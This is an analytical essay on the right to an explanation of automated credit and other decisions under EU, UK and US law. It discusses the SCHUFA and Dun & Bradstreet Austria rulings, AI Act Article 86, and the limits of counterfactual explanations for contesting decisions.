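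The main difficulty in applying Article 22 is deciding when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement has to be meaningful, so the article still covers a decision if an employee approves every score without looking. They also read the article as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. Solely automated decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

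Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use their data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked.

The GDPR's only plain statement that people can have a particular decision explained is in recital 71, part of its introductory text, and not in any of these articles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create obligations of their own.

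### The dispute over a right to explanation

In a 2017 paper, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR would not create a right to explanation, although some early commentators had said it would. They pointed out that Article 22 lists rights to human intervention, to state a view and to contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation, and that legislators had considered stronger wording. They also argued that the information required by Articles 13 and 14 can only describe how the system works in general, because controllers have to provide it when they collect the data, before any decision has been made. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it should have the same meaning.

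Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it enables people to exercise their other rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest a decision. They also saw no reason to limit Article 15 to general information, since a person can use that article after the decision has been made.

On the narrower reading, a bank could tell every refused applicant that it considers income, debts and payment history, and never say which of these had counted against them. Wachter and Mittelstadt did not think people should have to accept that. They and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, partly as a way for organisations to explain decisions voluntarily.

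### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan because of their score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied information.

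If that argument had succeeded, applicants would have had nobody to ask, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency, which did know, had not made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Credit agencies therefore owe people information directly. But the Court did not decide how much they must reveal about the logic, which was the subject of the next case.

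### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The claimant, known as CK, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, using an automated assessment, that CK could not afford it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court and claimed that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret.

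On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not justified withholding information. The agency had given CK little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The decision became final, but when CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce it, the council refused because it considered the duty fulfilled, although the agency had provided nothing new since the ruling.

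CK then sued the council in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what an order to explain actually required. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

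The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. CK had good reason to check it, because the information CK had received indicated very good credit standing, yet the agency had told the phone company that CK could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether "meaningful" information had to include the input data, their influence on the score and the reasons for this person's score. It also asked whether the explanation had to be good enough to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way", and whether CK had to be able to verify it. The other questions concerned trade secrets and other people's data. The Court of Justice paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA, then ruled on it on 27 February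 2025.

### What the Court said organisations must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

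The Court based part of its reasoning on differences between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian version to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish versions to important information. The English and German wording suggests information that is both understandable and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation should satisfy all of them.

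The Court based the rest of its reasoning on the law's purpose. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and the Court thought this right could not fully protect them unless they understood the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court also used recital 71 as evidence of what Article 15 was for, though not as a source of obligations in its own right.

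The judgment holds that sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Controllers also cannot use a system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it.

The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a formula, so a national court could still order disclosure of parts of the expert's list together with a plain account of what they mean. But the Court did not adopt the list as a minimum, and someone who receives a good explanation may still be unable to recalculate their score.

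The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. Such an explanation can be more useful than a list of weights. The three models in the earlier loan example produced identical Shapley shares, but an applicant could tell them apart if the lender reported whether a normal income, normal debt or only both together would have led to approval.

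The suggestion does not specify which data to vary or by how much, though, and the choice affects what the person learns. Varying income might help them get a contract next month, but it would not reveal discrimination by sex or age, which varying their sex or date of birth could. The Court left the choice to the Vienna court, and said only that the Vienna court "could" find this kind of explanation sufficient.

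The English text of the judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the controller used it. The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the rest of the ruling better, because a bare list of data would not explain any principles or show how a change in the data would alter the result.

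The words "actually applied" in effect legally require explanations to be faithful. Lenders that rely on LIME or SHAP could have trouble meeting this requirement, because those methods don't output the procedure that the model applied. The Court did not discuss post-hoc methods or say how close an approximation has to be.

The Court gave CK only limited ways to check the explanation. It said that people can use their general right of access to see whether the data about them are correct, and that CK could obtain the credit profile that the agency had sent to the phone company. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why that profile differed from the one it had shown CK. These rights are useful, but they do not let CK test whether the new explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that without such a test, a controller could provide false information.

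### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula could easily qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access whenever granting it would compromise a business or trade secret. Agencies could therefore refuse most requests by invoking such a secret.

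The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot fix the result in advance by statute. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's protected data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court must then weigh the interests on both sides case by case and decide how much the person may see.

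This takes the decision away from the company with the most to gain from secrecy. It does not guarantee that the applicant sees the formula, but in many cases the applicant may not need it, because a counterfactual can explain the decision without disclosing the weights. Many counterfactuals together would reveal more, and a competitor could collect them to try to reconstruct the model. The judgment does not address that risk.

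The procedure could also have provided a way to verify explanations. The Vienna court had asked whether a judge who received the secret material could check the explanation against it, but the Court mentioned only the balancing of interests in its answer. Authorities can separately demand any information they need for their work under the GDPR, so an authority could investigate whether an explanation is true. The applicant would have to trust the authority to do so.

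### What happened in Austria afterwards

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. Twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to draw its attention to the right of access in credit scoring.

The first reported order came from a different court, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), in a separate case. The court had suspended a 2018 complaint to wait for the CK ruling, and decided it on 28 May 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the credit agency had sent the complainant a three-page reply and denied taking any automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that it had twice sent scores about the complainant to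 other companies. The agency claimed trade secrecy but never gave the court the allegedly secret material, despite repeated requests. The court ordered it to provide a proper explanation within four weeks or face enforcement.

That case shows that the procedure for trade secrets can help a complainant, because an agency that will not submit its secrets to a judge loses its trade-secret argument. The remedy is slow, however, and this complainant waited more than six years for an order to explain.

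Later in 2025 the Austrian authority found that a credit agency had violated Article 22 by automatically calculating and passing on a risk indicator. The agency had also failed to tell the person about the automated decision or the logic behind it. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) published a redacted version of the decision. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes what appears to be the same decision and identifies the agency as KSV1870. None of the exceptions applied to KSV1870, because it had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. Unsere Wasserkraft, the energy company that used the score, could rely on the contract exception, but the authority reprimanded it for telling customers too little.

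If no exception to Article 22 applies, an agency in KSV1870's position cannot make the automated decision lawful by explaining it better.

### Whether the Uber fine was about explanation

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far also rests mainly on Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board, summarises the authority's decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or for customer ratings that were too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

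The authority found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, but it did not penalise Uber for refusing to explain a particular deactivation to a driver who asked. The summary cites Article 22 and Article 13, which sets out the duty to inform people when collecting their data, but not Article 15(1)(h). *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, likewise emphasises the complete absence of human intervention.

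The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," as quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The published decision does not divide the fine between the lack of human review and the lack of information. Uber has appealed. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

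In April 2026 the same authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft of guidance about the right to an explanation, including when an explanation has to be specific to the person. The law itself could also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that under this proposal, a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have taken it.

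### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Even after SCHUFA, the GDPR right does not cover a refusal by a loan officer who actually weighs a score against other evidence. Such a decision is not based solely on automated processing, and the lender does not draw strongly on the score. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the creditor for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to state their view, and a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. The right is much broader than one limited to "solely" automated decisions, but the directive covers only consumer credit. CK's phone contract would probably fall outside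 it, because paying monthly for a continuing service does not normally count as credit.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

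| Provision | Who must explain | What triggers the duty | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, which may be a credit agency | A request about a significant decision based solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor | A request about a credit assessment that involved automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
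| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | A request about a harmful, significant decision based on a listed system's output | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The AI Act requires the least detail about the model. An employer that rejects a job applicant might comply by saying that software ranked the applications, that a manager interviewed the top ten, and that the applicant ranked fortieth mainly for lack of experience. The Act does not require the employer to describe the software's logic, which may be realistic, since the employer probably bought the software and may not know how it works. But the "main elements of the decision" that the employer must explain could include whatever determined the ranking, and then the employer would need help from the supplier.

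Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. The GDPR already covers fully automated decisions, and the directive now covers consumer loans. Article 86 therefore matters most in other fields, such as hiring or university admissions, when a human makes the final decision with the help of AI.

Under all three provisions, people have to ask for an explanation, so they need to know that they can. A Dutch survey cited by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

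### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for systems listed in Annex III as 2 December 2027.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general date set by Article 113 of the Act. The amended text of Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps that date and lists exceptions to it. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and no exception covers Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not change the dates of obligations it did not specifically address.

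How much this means before December 2027 is still open to serious argument. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that makes a listed system high-risk is in Article 6, which is postponed because it belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III. A company could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk yet, so the right to explanation does not yet apply to any system.

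An applicant could answer that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that legislators postponed three named sections but not Chapter IX. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, also support the applicant's reading. They attribute the delay to late technical standards and late arrangements for assessing compliance, and a bank needs neither to tell someone what part a score played in a refusal. The applicant's reading seems better, but the text does not settle the question, so a company that refuses to explain before December 2027 has an arguable defence.

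The delay also weakens the right in practice. The postponed sections include the duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system (Article 26) and suppliers' duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output (Article 13). Until those duties begin, people may not know that they have anything to ask about, and the organisation they ask may not have a good answer.

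### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or to say that the applicant can request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The duty covers automated and human decisions alike, so lenders do not argue about whether a human was involved.

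The notices are short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders also do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. An American notice can therefore give less information than an explanation under the CK ruling, since the lender does not have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

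For scorecards, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Or it can compare the applicant with the average of everyone who applied. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scores 85:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
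|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Debt | 12 | 27 | 29 |
| Credit history | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Payment record | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Total | 85 | 103 | 130 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short most on debt (15 points), then income (10). Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is income (20), then debt (17). The lender could also list credit history and payment record in this second case, even though the applicant did better on both than people the lender approved. Both lists are lawful and accurately reflect the scorecard. As with baselines for Shapley values, the reasons depend on the comparison chosen, which the notice does not have to disclose.

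A neural network has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method to produce its reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history".

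The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and a court could still reach the circulars' conclusions about complex models. But lenders no longer have a current statement from the regulator that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving those reasons. The EU's highest court had adopted nearly the same position less than three months earlier.

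### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

American states have begun to extend the duty beyond credit, most ambitiously in the AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. When an AI system contributed to an adverse decision about someone's job, home, loan or another important matter, the law required the organisation to state the principal reasons and how the system had contributed. The organisation also had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then took up a new bill, SB 26-189, in 2026. The 2024 text is therefore a useful model of what a state might require, but not a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

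California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Businesses will have to notify people before using it and, if a person asks, explain its logic and how they used its output in that person's case. The rules may affect loans less than they appear to, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

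The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22 with the looser Articles 22A to 22D. According to Rijo, organisations may now take significant decisions automatically as long as they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, organisations must give people information about the decisions taken about them and let them state their view, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

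A British lender therefore no longer needs to fit a fully automated refusal into one of the three exceptions, but it must still tell the applicant about the decision. How much it must say is less certain than in the EU. British courts may consider the CK ruling but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice issued it after the United Kingdom had left the EU.

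## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

In CK's case, the Court of Justice treated an explanation as a means of contesting a decision. The argument is that if a lender tells a refused applicant how it reached the decision, the applicant will notice any mistake and take it to someone with the power to change the decision, who will correct it. Contestability is the ability to identify a fault and get someone to review it.

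An explanation completes only the first step, even when it is faithful. Whether the applicant can go further depends on what went wrong.

### One refusal with three possible faults

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. It puts one applicant's risk at 14% and explains that it would have approved them with an income of £30,000 instead of £22,000. That is true of the model, but the decision could still be faulty in any of these ways:

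- The applicant earns £32,000, and an employee typed £22,000 by mistake.
- The data are correct, but the model raised the applicant's risk from 8% to 14% because several of their online contacts had defaulted on loans.
- The data are correct and the lender may lawfully use all of them, but the model adds risk for anyone whose income varies from month to month. The applicant does seasonal farm work, and seasonal workers repay far more reliably than the model predicts.

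The applicant would notice the typing error at once and could prove it with a payslip. Wachter and colleagues considered finding such errors an important use of counterfactual explanations, because an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and a counterfactual shows which to check first. But the explanation helps here only because the lender happened to mention income. If the lender had said that it would have approved a smaller loan, the applicant would have had no particular reason to check the income figure.

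The same explanation hides the use of the contacts' defaults. To contest their use, the applicant has to find out that the defaults counted and know that they probably should not have. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Other people's debts are hard to classify as information about the applicant's own circumstances.

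A second counterfactual would expose the problem, since the lender would have approved the applicant without the contacts' defaults. But if those defaults had added only two points of risk, removing them would have left the applicant at 12% and the lender would still have refused, so no counterfactual that changed only this entry would exist. A feature attribution could still list the contacts with a small share, so it would be the better tool for finding an unlawful input that did not decide the outcome.

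Unlawful use can also be indirect. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can act as a proxy for race or gender. If a model used shopping habits as a proxy for sex, each applicant's explanation would mention shopping, and the disparity would appear only when someone compared the results for men and women.

Finding the seasonal worker's problem also requires a comparison. Suppose the lender looks up past borrowers whose risk of default the model had put at 9%, and finds 1,000 seasonal workers and 1,000 others. If the model were accurate, about 90 people in each group would have defaulted. Among the others, 90 did, but only 45 of the seasonal workers did, so the model put the seasonal workers' risk at twice its real level. If it also doubles the risk of seasonal workers it puts at 14%, as it did the applicant, then the applicant's real risk is about 7% and the lender should have approved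 the loan.

The applicant cannot do this calculation without other borrowers' records. Even the lender has to assume that the pattern continues above 10%, because it does not lend to anyone in that range. It could test this assumption by lending to a small random sample of the seasonal workers it would normally refuse.

An individual explanation may still help somewhat. An applicant who learns that irregular income counted against them could show a reviewer ten years of bank statements with money set aside for each winter. The reviewer might make an exception, but the lender would go on refusing other seasonal workers. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness or racial bias.

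Latanya Sweeney examined the Google advertisements shown for 2,184 racially associated names across two websites (Edwards and Veale, 2017, *Slave to the Algorithm?*). On one site, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Someone who saw one of these advertisements could not have discovered the pattern from an explanation of why they saw it.

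### Getting someone to change the decision

An applicant who has found a fault still needs a review that can fix it. Wachter and colleagues describe four forms this review could take under the GDPR, but the regulation's text does not make clear which of them an organisation has to offer. Not all four would fix the three faults in the loan example.

| Form of review | Typing error | Contacts' defaults | Seasonal work |
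|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides afresh and ignores the model | Fixes it | Fixes it if the person ignores the contacts too | Fixes it if the person judges seasonal income better than the model did |
| A person decides, with the model's score and the applicant's objections in view | Fixes it | Fixes it if the person discounts the score | Fixes it if the person discounts the score |
| A person checks the data and the processing, then the model decides again | Fixes it | Fixes it if the person removes the contacts from the calculation | Does not fix it unless someone changes the model |
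| The model decides again with no human involvement | Fixes it if the lender has corrected the entry | Does not fix it | Does not fix it |

Wachter and colleagues point out that if a person decides the case again without relying on the original decision, an explanation of that decision has no practical effect on the new one. They add that the applicant then loses the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions, because the new decision no longer rests solely on automated processing.

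Human review also fails if the reviewer will not overrule the system. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which officials relied on the results of opaque risk-assessment tools because the "computer said so". The tools contributed to discrimination against families.

### The case for counterfactuals, and its difficulties

Counterfactuals have practical advantages over other explanations. A lender can compute one without understanding its own network, an applicant needs no mathematics to read it, and it reveals nothing about other customers. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small neural network that predicted diabetes from eight measurements. For each person, they computed what would have led to a risk score of about 0.5. One person would have needed an insulin level of 154.3, and another would have needed different levels of both insulin and glucose. They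 wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

One difficulty is the number of counterfactuals to choose from. A model with 20 inputs offers 20 ways to change one input and 190 ways to change two. To choose among them in the diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues minimised the distance

Σ |change in input *j*| / MAD*ⱼ*

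where MAD*ⱼ*, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person lies from the median on that input. Suppose this is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. Raising an applicant's income by £8,000 then has a distance of 1, while paying off £3,000 of debt has a distance of 1.5. The method would report the income, even though paying off the debt would probably be easier.

Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, but they assume reasonable limits on the number, to protect trade secrets and stop people gaming the system. Within those limits, a lender can leave out the counterfactuals that would reveal what it wants to hide. Hiding things would be harder if applicants chose what to vary. Wachter and colleagues suggest something close to this, an online interface through which people or independent auditors could request counterfactuals. The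 applicant in the example would still need to know that the lender held data on their contacts before they could ask about it.

A counterfactual may also involve something the applicant cannot change. In one of Górski's examples, a lender would have approved the applicant if they had been 50 or younger. Some methods avoid this by recommending only steps the person can take, such as cancelling credit cards. That is sensible for someone who wants to reapply, but it leaves out the statement about age that could reveal discrimination.

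Even when a person can make the suggested change, it may alter other inputs to the model. The diabetes example changed each measurement independently of the others. If the refused applicant gets the extra £8,000 by moving to a new job, their time with their current employer drops to zero, and the lender might refuse them again if its model favours job stability. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem. A counterfactual can change several inputs together, but the lender would have to guess how the applicant intends to earn more.

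Advice also becomes outdated when the lender updates its model. An applicant might spend a year reaching £30,000 and then find that the new model requires £33,000. Wachter and colleagues propose that lenders keep using the same model for that person or promise by contract to approve them if they meet the condition within a set time. Lenders would probably keep that time short, because they would have to honour their promises even if they discovered that they had underestimated people's risk.

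A model update matters less to someone contesting a past decision if the lender can still say what the old model would have done. To do so, the lender has to compute the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the old model.

### Causes and justifications

A counterfactual identifies something that made a difference to the decision, but it doesn't show whether that factor should have mattered. That requires a justification, which is an argument that the decision was right. For example, "We refused you because your contacts had defaulted" could accurately explain a decision that nobody could defend.

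Górski builds on this difference, using philosophers' distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the ruling, not an account of the judge's neurons or mood. Górski thinks lenders owe their customers the same kind of explanation. A bank that buys a score from an agency should not be able to say only that the score was too low, just as a court that consults an expert cannot say only that the expert decided the case.

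In such a justification, the bank might say that the repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income, that its limit for everyone is 40% because people above that level often fall into arrears, and that it took the income figure from a March payslip. The applicant could dispute the payslip, the calculation or the policy.

Górski calls the explanations that lenders can produce with current technical methods a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they formally comply with transparency rules but have no real effect. Górski argues that developers created these methods for their own use, and that consumers need information they can act on, which the raw output does not provide. Górski cites studies in which people, including lawyers, were unsure how to interpret text with the most influential passages highlighted. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally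 worked with.

That evidence counts against giving people raw attributions, but less against counterfactuals. A refused applicant needs no training to understand that an income of £30,000 would have been enough, and can act on it by checking the figure or reapplying later. The claim that technical explanations alone fail to empower consumers therefore seems too strong. Górski is more convincing on the other two faults. If the lender had to defend the relevance of the contacts' defaults or the rule about irregular income, it might realise that it could not.

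The main objection to Górski is that a justification written afterwards may have nothing to do with the model. In the example, the lender could leave out the contacts and write that £22,000 is too little to support the loan. The income figure would be accurate and the reason lawful, but the lender would approve other people on £22,000 whose contacts had not defaulted. Górski suggests that a large language model could write these justifications, but concedes that they might be only "seemingly convincing" and proposes adding expert-written rules to support them.

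A separate rationale for a decision can also protect an algorithm from scrutiny. Górski describes a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the reoffending score, in which the courts accepted that its developer could keep the algorithm secret because the decision had a separate rationale.

The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. The law limits the reasons a judge can rely on, and a higher court can check them. Lenders have much more freedom to set their own policies, so they can find a respectable reason to refuse almost anyone. A justification would protect the applicant better if the lender also had to show that its stated reasons led to the refusal. It could test this by rerunning the model without the other inputs that had counted against the applicant. If the model then approved the loan, the stated reasons would not be the real ones.

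### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale feared that the search for a right to an explanation would lead to a "transparency fallacy", which *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017) defines as an illusion of remedy without substantive help. They argue that individual privacy rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, who has to find out about a problem and then pursue it. They also think these rights are poorly suited to algorithmic harms, which typically come from how algorithms classify groups.

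They also found a circular problem in the GDPR. The law sets stricter rules for automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as race. But to invoke those rules, a person needs to know whether the decision used such data, and they may need an explanation to find out.

Some of their legal doubts are out of date because the Court of Justice has confirmed the right they considered uncertain. Their point about groups still holds, as the seasonal worker's case shows.

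Recent evidence suggests that explanations may discourage challenges. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, participants who received no explanation rated their intention to appeal at 5.26 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The reported figures do not show whether the explanations put people off hopeless appeals, which would be a good result, or appeals that would have succeeded. Litigants with something at stake may also behave differently.

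Edwards and Veale would put more effort into building better systems and into letting regulators and campaign groups review whole systems for accuracy and bias. These reviewers could find the error about seasonal workers, but they need to know where to look. Individual complaints can help with that, as drivers' complaints did in the Dutch case against Uber.

Researchers have tried to work out what kind of explanation would satisfy the law, apparently without much success. In 2026, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a systematic review of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that, according to the review, most of this literature fails to make the connection. That finding concerns research papers, so it does not show how often the explanations that lenders send are useless.

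Part of the difficulty is that different laws require explanations for different purposes. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements from fiduciary duties, data protection law, and the law on product safety and liability. For instance, a company director who relies on a model's forecast needs to know whether the forecast is sound, while a refused applicant needs grounds to challenge the decision.

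*The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to test explanations on legal scholars. The scholars found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they helped people exercise their rights. The study could not establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' view of whether an explanation complied depended closely on whether it would let someone exercise their rights, which suggests that they, like the Court, saw the law's purpose as letting people challenge decisions.

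### When several firms make one decision

Unlike the lender in the example so far, a real lender often doesn't hold all the evidence. It might buy its scores from an agency that gets income figures from a data broker and runs a model built by a software company. The lender would then know the score and its own 10% limit, but perhaps little else. Since the SCHUFA ruling, an applicant can often demand an explanation directly from the agency, but may still have to question several firms to find one fault.

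Each of the three faults would be in a different place. The broker would have to correct the typing error, or the wrong income could appear again in the next application. The agency would know that the contacts' defaults had counted. Perhaps nobody could see the error about seasonal workers, because only the lender knows who repaid and only the software company knows how the model treats irregular income. Górski adds that firms may not know how a system works beyond their own part of it, sometimes because of trade secrets.

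In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law has become better at naming the organisation that owes an explanation, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to give one. Companies often record what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they may not record the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without those records, it can be impossible to tell which version produced a disputed result, and nobody can then compute a reliable counterfactual for it.

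A company cannot recover these records once a supplier has replaced the model, so it has to plan for challenges before it makes any decisions. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on courts' use of AI, similarly treats explanation as a substantive requirement that safeguards "contestation by design", as well as a procedural right. A lender that buys a score could have a contract requiring the agency to keep the inputs and a working copy of the model for as long as the customer can challenge the decision.

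## Whether explanations make trust better founded

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation has to decide, perhaps dozens of times a day, whether to follow it, and may not learn for years whether the decision was right. Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions rest on the assumption that the overseer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Developers often offer explanations to help with this, on the theory that an officer who sees the reasons for a recommendation will follow it when they are good and overrule it when they are not.

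This theory conflates the claim that explanations make people trust a system more with the claim that they make people trust the right outputs. The officer needs the second to be true. An explanation that persuaded people to accept every output, right or wrong, would raise trust but leave it worse founded. Even the first claim does not always hold. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) notes that explanations may increase trust in some contexts but not in all.

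### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

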